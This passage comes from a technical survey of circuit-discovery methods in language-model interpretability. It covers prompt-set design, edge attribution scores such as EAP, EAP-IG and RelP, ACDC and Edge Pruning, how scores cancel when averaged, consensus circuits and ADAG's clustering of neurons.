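Filtering can also leave prompts on which the model didn't use the intended mechanism. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40. It will guess right about 10 times, so 10 of the 70 surviving prompts, or 14%, are lucky guesses. The discarded prompts may also be the ones an auditor most needs to understand. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compares GPT-2 small's features on the IOI prompts it gets right with those on the prompts it gets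 wrong. Keeping the failures as a separate stratum takes little extra work and allows that comparison.

Near-duplicates make a prompt set look larger than it is. In the original IOI dataset, 15 templates in two orders with 9,900 ordered pairs of names give 297,000 prompts, even before the places and objects vary, yet there are only 30 sentence patterns. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

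n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number per pattern, and ρ is the correlation between results on two prompts from the same pattern. With 30 patterns, 100 prompts each and a correlation of 0.2 (an invented value), 3,000 prompts are worth about 144 independent ones. Raising the total to 30,000 brings this only to 149. Past a certain point, only new patterns help.

A class can also mix tasks. Answering a science question with a letter requires knowing some science and matching the answer to its label, and the model may do these in quite separate ways. In the question about the brown box, the prompt contains the answer, so the model mainly has to match it to a label. Mueller and colleagues analyse the easy and hard science questions separately because accuracy differs so much between them. When a mixture is unavoidable, labelling every prompt with its subtask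 lets researchers separate the results later.

Finally, a circuit can overfit the prompts used to find it. Holding out a random tenth of the prompts is weak protection if the same names and sentence patterns appear in both parts. For IOI, MIB divides its 43 templates, 166 first names and lists of objects and places into four non-overlapping groups for finding circuits, tuning the method, public testing and private testing. Researchers can't see the private set and must submit their circuits for scoring. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used MIB, and the leaderboard remains open.

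Splitting by vocabulary has a drawback because some nodes are specific to particular words. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that early parts of their model mostly handled individual tokens. They had no reason to expect these parts to work on held-out sentences with different words, so they measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. This choice is reasonable, but it leaves the earliest layers untested.

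### Finding behaviour classes automatically

All of this assumes someone has thought of the behaviour to study. Marks and colleagues also tried to avoid this assumption by adapting a method by Michaud and colleagues that groups pieces of text by what happens inside the model.

The researchers searched The Pile, a large public collection of text, for places where the small model Pythia-70M predicted the next token correctly and with high confidence (a probability above roughly 74% or 90%, depending on the experiment). They dropped cases where the same pair of tokens had occurred earlier in the passage, since the model could simply copy those. For each remaining case, they recorded a vector describing the model's internal state. Depending on the version, the vector held activations, estimates of how much each activation affected the prediction, or gradients with respect to the model's parameters.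 A clustering algorithm then grouped cases with similar vectors, using 8,192 cases in most versions and 100,000 in one. The researchers treated each cluster as an input class and traced a circuit for it. Because they had no corrupted prompts, they estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero.

The pipeline produced thousands of circuits without anyone naming a behaviour in advance. Two clusters, one for continuing a numbered sequence and one for predicting "to" before a verb, each looked like a single behaviour until the researchers examined the circuits. In the second cluster, the model used one mechanism for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to".

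Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of these clusters an important open problem, and it is hard to see how to evaluate them without some circularity. If the algorithm groups prompts because the model processes them similarly, we should expect them to share a circuit. The clusters also contain only confident, correct predictions, so the problem with discarding errors applies to them too. Each cluster is a list of examples with no definition in words, so an auditor who wanted new prompts for it would have to run the model on new text and assign each case to the nearest cluster.

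MIB, published a year later, and the competition built on it both returned to tasks chosen by people. A benchmark needs a fixed contrast for every prompt, which clusters of natural text don't provide. For now, clustering seems more useful for discovering behaviours that nobody thought to look for. A researcher can then describe each behaviour and build a proper prompt set for it.

### A checklist for a prompt set

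- Write the class down as a procedure that someone else could follow to draw new prompts.
- Specify the output, including which tokens the score compares and at what position.
- List the shortcuts that could produce the right answer, such as copying the first name, and check that each one fails on the set.
- Choose the strata, the number of prompts in each and their weights before tracing anything.
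- For every corrupted prompt, note what changes and what stays the same, and confirm that the model can handle it. For every average, name the prompts that went into it.
- Report how many prompts each filter removed, including filters on token length, and keep the ones the model got wrong.
- Count sentence patterns as well as prompts.
- Label each prompt with its subtask.
- Hold out whole templates and sets of fillers, and leave them alone until the circuit is final.
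- Check the circuit on a random sample of natural text, or limit the claim to the templates.

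## Scoring every prompt and averaging the scores

Researchers usually build a class-level circuit from a prompt set in four steps. They score every edge on every pair of clean and corrupted prompts, average each edge's scores over the pairs, keep the edges with the largest averages, and delete any that are no longer on a path from the input to the output. The scores may be poor estimates of the effect of patching each edge. Even if they are accurate on every prompt, averaging them can produce a circuit that doesn't describe any of the prompts.

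### The exact effect of an edge

The scores are meant to measure what happens when an experimenter patches one edge. Let L be a loss, a number that falls as the model does better. For IOI, it could be the logit difference with its sign reversed. The exact effect of an edge *e* on one prompt is

Δ(e) = L(clean prompt, with *e* set to its corrupted value) − L(clean prompt)

Suppose corrupting an edge lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3 to 1. The loss rises from −3 to −1, so the edge's effect is 2. An edge with a positive effect supports the right answer, and one with a negative effect works against it.

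Exact patching takes a separate forward pass for each edge on each prompt, as it does for each node. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Measuring all of them on 1,000 prompt pairs would take about 32.5 million forward passes.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the gradient shortcut to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from node *u* to node *v*, the score is

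EAP(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇ᵥL

Here z(u) and z′(u) are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, respectively, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v* on the clean prompt. The score is the change in what *u* sends to *v*, multiplied by how sensitive the loss is to that change. If the output of *u* changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

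The method takes little compute because the input to *v* is a sum of earlier outputs, so one gradient serves every edge into *v*. For each pair, two forward passes give all the outputs and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Scoring 1,000 pairs therefore takes 2,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes instead of the 32.5 million.

The estimates can be rough. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact effects on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP tended to overestimate effects by about a factor of two. For the worst cases, the researchers gradually moved the edge's activation from its clean to its corrupted value. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted too large a change. The more recent *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) also criticises attribution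 patching and proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for the curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores.

EAP can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose the loss is 1 − z when an activation z is below 1, and 0 when z is 1 or more. The clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, so patching raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the loss is flat around 2, so the gradient and the edge's EAP score are both zero. The same problem rules out using EAP with KL divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. On the clean prompt, the model is being compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero too.

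Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's answer was EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

EAP-IG(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, for the clean and corrupted prompts. The method runs the model on blends of the two, starting near the corrupted prompt and ending at the clean one. In the example above, if the activation changes in proportion to the blend, five steps give gradients of −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, −0.4, by the change of −2 gives 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice, so EAP-IG is at most about five times slower than EAP.

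They tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, subject-verb agreement and naming the country for a capital city. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, and much more faithful on some. On IOI, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact effects quickly passed 0.8.

Exact effects did not always give the best circuit. One task was to complete phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with a category like "gems". EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges for this task, and neither circuit built from exact effects did as well. This can happen because an exact effect measures what changes when one edge is corrupted and the rest of the model is intact, whereas a circuit has to work when nearly all the other edges are corrupted. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG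 circuit may owe its high score to missing heads that make the right answer less likely.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe relevance patching, the method that Arora and colleagues later used to score neurons. It costs the same as EAP but replaces the gradient with another quantity. For a node *n*, the score is

RelP(n) = (z′(n) − z(n)) · ρ(n)

The coefficient ρ(n) comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a model's output among its parts, layer by layer, and aims to keep the total constant. In a transformer, this mostly means treating the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants during the backward pass, and the activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. Where two signals multiply each other, the technique halves the credit to avoid counting it twice.

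Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 IOI pairs in eight models. RelP improved most on attribution patching for the residual stream and the MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, while attribution patching's had a correlation of 0.006, which made them useless there. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, possibly because holding attention weights constant gives a node no credit for changing where a later head attends. Attribution graphs also miss this effect. Unlike plain gradients, RelP needs a suitable set of rules for each model architecture.

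### From scores to a circuit

The usual method ranks edges by the absolute value of their average score and keeps the top *n*. Using the absolute value keeps edges that work against the right answer. Ranking by signed score would produce a circuit that performs better but describes the model less accurately, because those edges are part of how the model arrives at its output.

Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search instead of taking the top *n* edges, because it produced more faithful circuits. They aimed for a circuit that had 1–2% of the model's edges and recovered at least 85% of its performance.

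The last step removes dead ends. If a node has no incoming edges in the circuit, all its inputs are corrupted and it can't pass on anything about the clean prompt. If it has no outgoing edges, nothing it computes reaches the output. Deleting such nodes may leave others without incoming or outgoing edges, so the procedure repeats until no dead ends remain.

Pruning can reveal how bad a set of scores is. On subject-verb agreement, EAP selected so many heads with no incoming edges that pruning deleted its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits entirely. Its 1,000-edge circuit shrank to 807 edges, while EAP-IG's shrank to 916. EAP had not given a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which a faithful circuit for this task needs. These problems can't be seen from the number of edges selected, so a report should also give the number left after pruning.

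### Choosing edges for the whole dataset at once

Scoring edges one at a time ignores how they interact. Suppose two edges carry the same information, and either is enough for the right answer. Corrupting one alone changes nothing, so both get a score near zero and the circuit omits both. Two other methods instead search for a set of edges that works on the dataset as a whole.

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery, 2023) does this by greedy removal. It starts with the full graph, tries removing each edge, and permanently discards the edge if the effect on the chosen metric is below a threshold. In the example of the two interchangeable edges, ACDC would discard whichever it tested first. Removing the second would then have a large effect on the metric, so ACDC would keep it. The resulting circuit works, but which of the two edges it contains depends on the order of testing.

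The number of tests ACDC runs grows in proportion to the number of edges, according to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024). This makes ACDC impractical for large models such as CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges.

Bhaskar and colleagues developed Edge Pruning, which learns the whole circuit together. Every edge gets a mask α between 0 and 1, and the input to node *v* becomes a blend of clean and corrupted outputs:

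input to v = Σᵤ [α(u→v) × z(u) + (1 − α(u→v)) × z′(u)]

*v* receives the clean output of *u* when the mask is 1 and the corrupted output when it is 0. Gradient descent adjusts the masks but not the model's weights. It minimises the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. After training, the circuit keeps only the edges whose masks exceed a threshold, such as 0.5.

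The researchers compared the three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with 30 templates and about 3.4% of the edges kept. Lower divergence is better:

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

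Picking between the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so at this size both the ACDC and the EAP circuits describe the model's predictions less well than random guessing does. EAP also got slightly worse with 500 times as much data. More prompts reduce the sampling error in an average, but they can't correct a biased score or make the average the right thing to compute. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes because the researchers fixed the number of training steps, so with 200 examples it trains on each one many times.

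Edge Pruning's developers ran this comparison themselves, in a setting where the older methods perform worst. The gaps were much smaller on a version of IOI with only one template. Edge Pruning also uses more memory, because it has to store every earlier node's output separately so that each later node can receive its own blend of them. The researchers needed 32 high-end graphics processors to run it on CodeLlama-13B. The resulting circuit had 1,041 edges and evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model.

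### Which methods lead

MIB offers a more neutral comparison. For each method, the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combines the results into two scores. The first is higher when circuits do the task well, and the second penalises circuits for doing either better or worse than the full model. The second is the better guide to how the model works, including the parts that hurt its performance. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods (which include EAP and EAP-IG) and methods that learn masks did best at finding circuits.

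*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that, in a competition built on MIB, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were both particularly effective. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, explored different ways of combining methods. RelP's original tests covered IOI and subject-verb agreement but not MIB, so they don't show where it would rank there. Other gradient-based scores include conductance, which measures how much of an integrated gradient flows through a given unit.

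Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC on the edges that remained after EAP, which identified the relevant edges better than EAP alone. Bhaskar and colleagues similarly suggest using EAP before Edge Pruning. The first pass can delete an edge that the second would have kept, so the first pass should keep a generous number of edges.

### What the average hides

Suppose now that the scores are perfect. The table below gives invented scores for five edges on six prompts, three from each of two templates:

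| Edge | Template 1 | Template 2 | Mean | Mean absolute value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6, 6, 6 | −6, −6, −6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 30, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A researcher who keeps the three edges with the largest means gets a circuit of E, B and C. The model doesn't use this circuit on any prompt. E matters on only one of the six prompts, and B and C never matter on the same prompt. The circuit also leaves out A and D, the only two edges that matter on every prompt.

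An edge's mean score is the amount by which the average loss would rise if the researcher corrupted that edge on every prompt. For D, this is zero, because the damage on the first template exactly offsets the improvement on the second. Anyone who only wants to know which edges affect average performance can ignore D. But an explanation of how the model completes these sentences has to include D, because its score has magnitude 6 on every one of them. Ranking edges by absolute value after averaging still puts D at the bottom, because its mean is already zero.

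Taking absolute values before averaging solves that problem. The top three edges are then D, E and B, which are the three largest on the first prompt but describe the other five prompts poorly. Of the edges that matter on the second template, the circuit contains only D and lacks C, the strongest. The mean absolute value also discards the sign, so a reader can't tell that D supports the right answer in one template and opposes it in the other.

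Ranking by the median removes the outlier E and selects B, C and A. D still cancels out, and the circuit still includes both B and C. The medians of B and C are each halfway between zero and the edge's usual score, but only because the prompts are split evenly between the two templates. With one more prompt from the first template, the medians become 9 for B, 6 for D, 3 for A and 0 for C, so the top three are exactly the circuit for an ordinary prompt from that template. If the extra prompt came from the second template instead, the top three by absolute size would be C, D and A. The median therefore tends to describe whichever template has more prompts, and a single prompt can switch it from one to the other.

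We can also keep any prompt from dominating by dividing each score by the total absolute score on its prompt before averaging absolute values. D then ranks first, followed by C and B, and E drops to last. This is an improvement, but the model still never uses the resulting set as a whole.

The class contains two circuits, and three edges are not enough to cover both. A set of four edges (A, B, C and D) would cover five of the prompts completely and include most of the edges for the remaining prompt. ACDC and Edge Pruning might well find this set, because they evaluate how edges work together. But they also optimise an average over the dataset and return a single set of edges, which would not show that B belongs to one template and C to the other.

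Taking the median within each template correctly gives B, D and A for the first template and C, D and A for the second. This works because the researcher already knows which prompts belong together. Another approach is to find a circuit for each prompt and count how often each edge appears, instead of averaging.

Whichever summary researchers choose, they can also store the individual scores. For 1,000 prompts and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the full table takes about 130 megabytes at four bytes per number. Even for CodeLlama-13B, the table would take about 16 gigabytes. With the table saved, anyone can plot an edge's scores by template and see within minutes whether it behaves like A, D or E.

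### Cancellation across token positions

Scores can also cancel within a single prompt. An attention head or MLP block operates at every token position, so an edge between two of them has a separate effect at each. Most automatic methods add these effects together and then decide whether to include the edge everywhere or nowhere. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another. Its total is zero, so it ranks below edges with totals of 2 and 4.

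Adding scores across positions can also favour the wrong edges even when no scores have opposite signs. For example, an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other has a total of 2, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both and has a total of 3, even though it has the largest effect at any single position.

Haklay and colleagues measured the first problem by ranking the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI in two ways. They took absolute values at every position before adding for one ranking, and for the other they added across positions first, which allows cancellation, and then took absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. Rankings made the same way from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%, so sampling noise explains little of the gap. In a similar test of the second problem, the two methods differed by 17.5% and the different samples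 by 3.6%.

The method gives every node a separate copy at each token position. Edges that stay at one position get the usual EAP score. Edges between positions run through attention heads, which use three vectors to move information. The query and key together determine how much one position attends to another, and the value is what the head moves. For each vector, the method computes what the head's output would be if that vector alone came from the corrupted prompt, subtracts the actual output, and multiplies the difference by the gradient at the head's output. This handles the head's attention calculation exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only for the layers above.

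The researchers first tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", using 500 prompts to find the circuit and 500 to evaluate it. Position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the older kind, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction follows from the definition, since the older kind has to include an edge at every position even if it matters at only one. The smaller circuit is still more informative, because it shows where in the sentence each edge matters.

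These prompts all have the same number of tokens, with the same role at each position. Most datasets lack this alignment, so averaging position by position would mix unrelated words. Haklay and colleagues deal with this by using a dataset schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another would both have the label "Subject", even though one is longer. The score of an edge between two spans is

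score(e) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₑ′ score(e′ on prompt x)

where N is the number of prompts and the inner sum covers all the token-level edges *e′* that run between those two spans on prompt *x*. To test the circuit, the researchers convert each span-level edge back into the matching token-level edges on every prompt.

Writing a schema by hand is slow and requires some knowledge of the task and the model, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply schemas. In one version, they also used a gradient score to mark the tokens that most influenced the studied model's output, and told Claude to take these marks into account.

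The researchers tested the schemas on three tasks, using GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B. They measured how often the circuit's top token matched the full model's. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. The automatic schemas with marked tokens did about as well as schemas written by people, and slightly better on IOI in Llama 3 8B.

The prompts about years suggest why the marks helped. The human schema and the one with marked tokens both split the starting year into two spans, one for the first two digits and one for the last two. Without the marks, Claude put all four digits in one span. The model has to compare the last two digits with its answer, so a schema should separate them from the century. On these prompts, the unmarked schema gave less faithful circuits at small sizes, but it did better at larger sizes.

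Schemas narrow the class of inputs that a claim can cover. Every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order, so "John gave a drink to Mary at the store" and "At the store, John gave a drink to Mary" could not share a schema that labels the place separately. The pipeline also drops prompts that Claude fails to label validly, up to 10% of the dataset, and these may well be the prompts with the most unusual structure.

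Schemas also don't remove the cancellation in the five-edge table, because the formula adds signed scores within each span and then averages them over prompts. An edge that always connects the same two spans, but supports the right answer in half the prompts and opposes it in the other half, would still score zero.

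## Combining per-prompt graphs and describing the result

Instead of averaging scores, researchers can find a circuit for each prompt and then combine the circuits. Take the five-edge table and keep the three edges with the largest absolute scores on each prompt. The first prompt gives a circuit of E, B and D. The other two prompts from the first template give B, D and A, and all three from the second template give C, D and A. Counting how often each edge appears gives a very different ranking from averaging:

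| Edge | Circuits that contain it | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| D | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| A | 5 of 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 of 6 | 4.5 |
| C | 3 of 6 | 4 |
| E | 1 of 6 | 5 |

D, which averaging discards, now comes first. E has the largest average and comes last.

### Union, intersection and frequency thresholds

The union of the six circuits contains every edge that appears in at least one of them, so it contains all five. The intersection contains only the edges that appear in all six, which leaves D. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a rule that covers everything in between. They keep the top K% of nodes on each prompt and then define the consensus circuit as

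S(P) = all nodes that appear in at least a share P of the per-prompt circuits

In the example, a 50% threshold keeps edges D, A, B and C, and a 75% threshold keeps D and A. A 100% threshold gives the intersection.

Union and intersection both depend heavily on the number of prompts. An edge that gets into 1% of circuits by accident has a 95% chance of being in the union of 300 of them. An edge that appears in 99% of circuits has only a 37% chance of being in the intersection of 100, and almost no chance with 1,000. With a frequency threshold, more prompts only improve the estimate of each edge's frequency.

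Edges near the threshold are still a problem. One more prompt from the first template would reduce C's frequency to 3 in 7, or 43%, and a 50% threshold would then exclude it. Even with 100 random prompts, an estimated frequency near 50% is typically off by about five percentage points. Publishing the frequencies is therefore better than publishing only the edges that passed.

The counts also depend on the cutoff for each prompt. A has a score of 3 on all six prompts, but is left out of one circuit because E takes its place. An edge that always ranked fourth would have a frequency of zero, however close its score was to that of the third edge. Keeping every edge above a stated share of the total score avoids this, and allows larger circuits on prompts where more edges matter.

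Like the mean absolute value, counting discards the sign of each score, although separate counts for positive and negative scores would restore it. Counting also discards size, so E's score of 30 counts the same as A's score of 3. To take size into account, Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, offer a tool that pools a feature's scores over several phrasings of a fact using a power mean:

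M(p) = ((|s₁|ᵖ + … + |sₙ|ᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the mean absolute score. A larger p favours edges with one very high score, and a smaller p favours edges that matter on many prompts. In the five-edge example, E ranks first with p = 2, at about 12.2. With p = ½, E scores about 0.8 and the order is D, A, B, C, E, which agrees with the counts. Friedman and Song released the tool without evaluating it, so there is no evidence yet on which p to choose.

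### When prompts share a method but not nodes

A consensus circuit may not work as a circuit. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about state capitals by first identifying the state. Every graph contains features for some state, but the Texas features may appear in only one or two of them. Keeping only the features that appear in at least 50% of the graphs would preserve the "capital" features but drop the features for every state, removing the middle step of the reasoning. The union of the graphs would include every state's features, but the model doesn't use all of them to answer any one question.

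This gets worse as the nodes get finer. When Li and Subramani used individual neurons as nodes and a threshold of 100%, the consensus circuits were nearly empty.

Token positions cause a similar difficulty because they rarely line up between prompts. Friedman and Song therefore track features and ignore positions. If this involves adding signed scores across positions, positive and negative scores can cancel. In tests on five models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that this cancellation removed 7–13% of the total absolute score. Counting a feature as present if it appears at any position avoids the cancellation but still hides where the feature acts.

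All these rules apply to stored per-prompt circuits, which *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) represents as rows of zeros and ones. Those rows are worth keeping, like the full table of scores, because knowing only how often each edge appears doesn't show which edges appear together.

### Feature weights averaged over a dataset

Another way to combine graphs is to start from the connections between features, which are the same on every prompt, and use a dataset to find which ones matter. Ameisen and colleagues call these fixed connections virtual weights. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder has an encoder vector, the direction it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector for each layer it writes to. The virtual weight V(s→t) from a source feature s to a target feature t is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of s's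 decoder vectors for the layers between them.

With millions of features writing to the same residual stream, nearly every pair has some virtual weight between them. Two features may have a large weight but never be active together, so the connection has no effect in practice, a problem called interference. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

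They reduced interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a statistic from real text. The first version is the expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA(s→t) = E[1(a(t) > 0) × a(s)] × V(s→t)

Here a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the source and target, E is the average over the dataset, and 1(a(t) > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The second version gives more weight to places where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have less to do with a feature's main meaning. It is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

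TWERA(s→t) = (E[a(s) × a(t)] / E[a(t)]) × V(s→t)

Suppose the target is active at 1% of positions, the source always has an activation of 4 at those positions, and the virtual weight is 0.5. ERA is 0.01 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.02, while TWERA is 4 × 0.5 = 2. ERA measures the connection's contribution across the whole dataset, so it is small for any target that is rarely active, whereas TWERA measures the source's contribution when the target is active. If the two features were never active together, both would be zero, even if the virtual weight were 50.

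When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. The new list still included the two sensible connections from the original list, one to another "say a game name" feature and one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

ERA is close to an average of attribution graphs, but a connection's scores cannot cancel across prompts. Activations are never negative and the virtual weight is fixed, so the connection has the same sign on every prompt. The target feature's effect on the correct answer can still cancel, because a feature that promotes "Mary" helps on one IOI prompt and hurts on another.

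Both measures include only the direct route through the residual stream at one position, not anything that attention heads move between positions, so they miss a large part of most circuits. Ameisen and colleagues also found that some connections with tiny virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the activation statistics do more than remove interference. Both measures also understate inhibition. If a source reliably switches a target off, the two are rarely active together, so both measures will be close to zero even though the connection matters a great deal.

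For addition, the researchers used a simpler filter. They kept every feature that was active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, which left 2,931 features in their 18-layer model, and drew the virtual weights between them. Most of the connections in the resulting graphs were interpretable. Features for the two numbers fed into lookup-table features for particular combinations, which fed into features for the sum.

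That filter is a frequency threshold of 0.1%, far below the 50% that would be natural for a consensus circuit. The low threshold suits the task because only 2% of the sums add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order, so a 50% threshold could easily remove the lookup table used for those sums.

### Grouping features by their role

Someone still has to work out what the combined graph's nodes do, whatever rule produced it. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In the acronym example from earlier, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so they treat the three features as one unit. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features on their decoder vectors or connections, but none of the methods they tried covered all the kinds of group they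 needed.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both the grouping and the labelling for a whole dataset of prompts. It first traces a circuit for each prompt with RelP, starting from the five most likely next tokens, and keeps every neuron whose attribution score exceeds 0.5% of those tokens' combined logits. Tracing 10,000 addition prompts took about six hours on four GPUs, so tracing every prompt in a fairly large class is practical.

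The next step is to give each neuron an attribution profile on each prompt. The profile has two parts:

input(i) = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i), for each token *i* in the prompt

output(j) = m × ∂logit(j)/∂m, for each candidate next token *j*

Here m is the neuron's activation and x(i) is the embedding of token *i*. The first part estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second part estimates how much the neuron contributed to each possible answer. On the Dallas question, a neuron might get most of its activation from "Dallas" and contribute positively to the answer "Austin".

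Researchers more often label a neuron using the text that activates it most and the tokens it promotes directly. This method can miss influences from distant text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found that the preceding eight tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers.

The method then measures how similar two neurons are. On each prompt where both appear in the circuit, it computes the cosine similarity *u* of their input profiles and the cosine similarity *v* of their output profiles. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2uv/(u + v). The final similarity is the average of these values over the prompts the two neurons share:

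S(i, j) = (1/N) Σ 2uv/(u + v)

where N is the number of shared prompts. The harmonic mean is high only when both parts agree. If two neurons respond to the same words but have mostly different effects, with u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, their similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary mean would give 0.5. If their effects are opposite, it is zero.

Averaging similarity over shared prompts avoids penalizing a neuron for being absent from a circuit. But a pair that appears together once and happens to match gets the same similarity as a pair that matches on all 50 prompts. Neurons that never appear together get a similarity of zero, even if one does for Texas exactly what the other does for California.

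Finally, the method treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network, and uses spectral clustering to divide the network into groups with strong links inside and weak links between. It computes the normalised Laplacian

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where D is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors with the *k* smallest eigenvalues give each neuron a set of coordinates, and the standard k-means algorithm sorts the neurons into *k* clusters. The researchers choose *k* by hand.

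Language models write the cluster labels. For each cluster, an explainer model writes several descriptions based on the average profile, and a simulator model predicts the profile from each description alone. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The pipeline keeps the description with the highest score, and another model shortens it to a label such as "Dallas Texas".

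### How well ADAG does on state capitals

The researchers compared their clustering with standard methods that take all the profiles joined together as input. With 64 clusters on the state-capitals questions, the results were:

| Method | Variation in cluster size | Silhouette score | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| K-means | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
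| Spectral clustering | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

The first column is the standard deviation of cluster size divided by the mean. A high value usually means one cluster contains most of the neurons. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer neurons are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The last column is the share of neuron pairs within a cluster that push every candidate answer in opposite directions. Without Laplacian normalisation, the size variation rose to 3.05 and the share of opposing pairs to 11.7%.

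ADAG is clearly better than the baselines here, but its silhouette score of 0.19 is low, so many neurons must sit near the border between clusters. The measures also reflect the researchers' view of what makes a good cluster, and the researchers designed the similarity formula to keep opposing neurons apart. The table can't show whether the clusters match units the model itself uses.

To test the descriptions separately, the researchers had an expert and the explainer model describe eight human-made groups from the Dallas circuit. For inputs, the model's descriptions scored 0.774 on average and the expert's 0.779. For outputs, the model's scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. I would be cautious about the gap for outputs, because the model's figure is for the best of 20 attempts and a language model did the scoring.

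The researchers then ran the whole pipeline and switched off one cluster at a time. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both effects fit the clusters' labels. For 22 of the 25 clusters tested on this question, switching off the cluster changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points.

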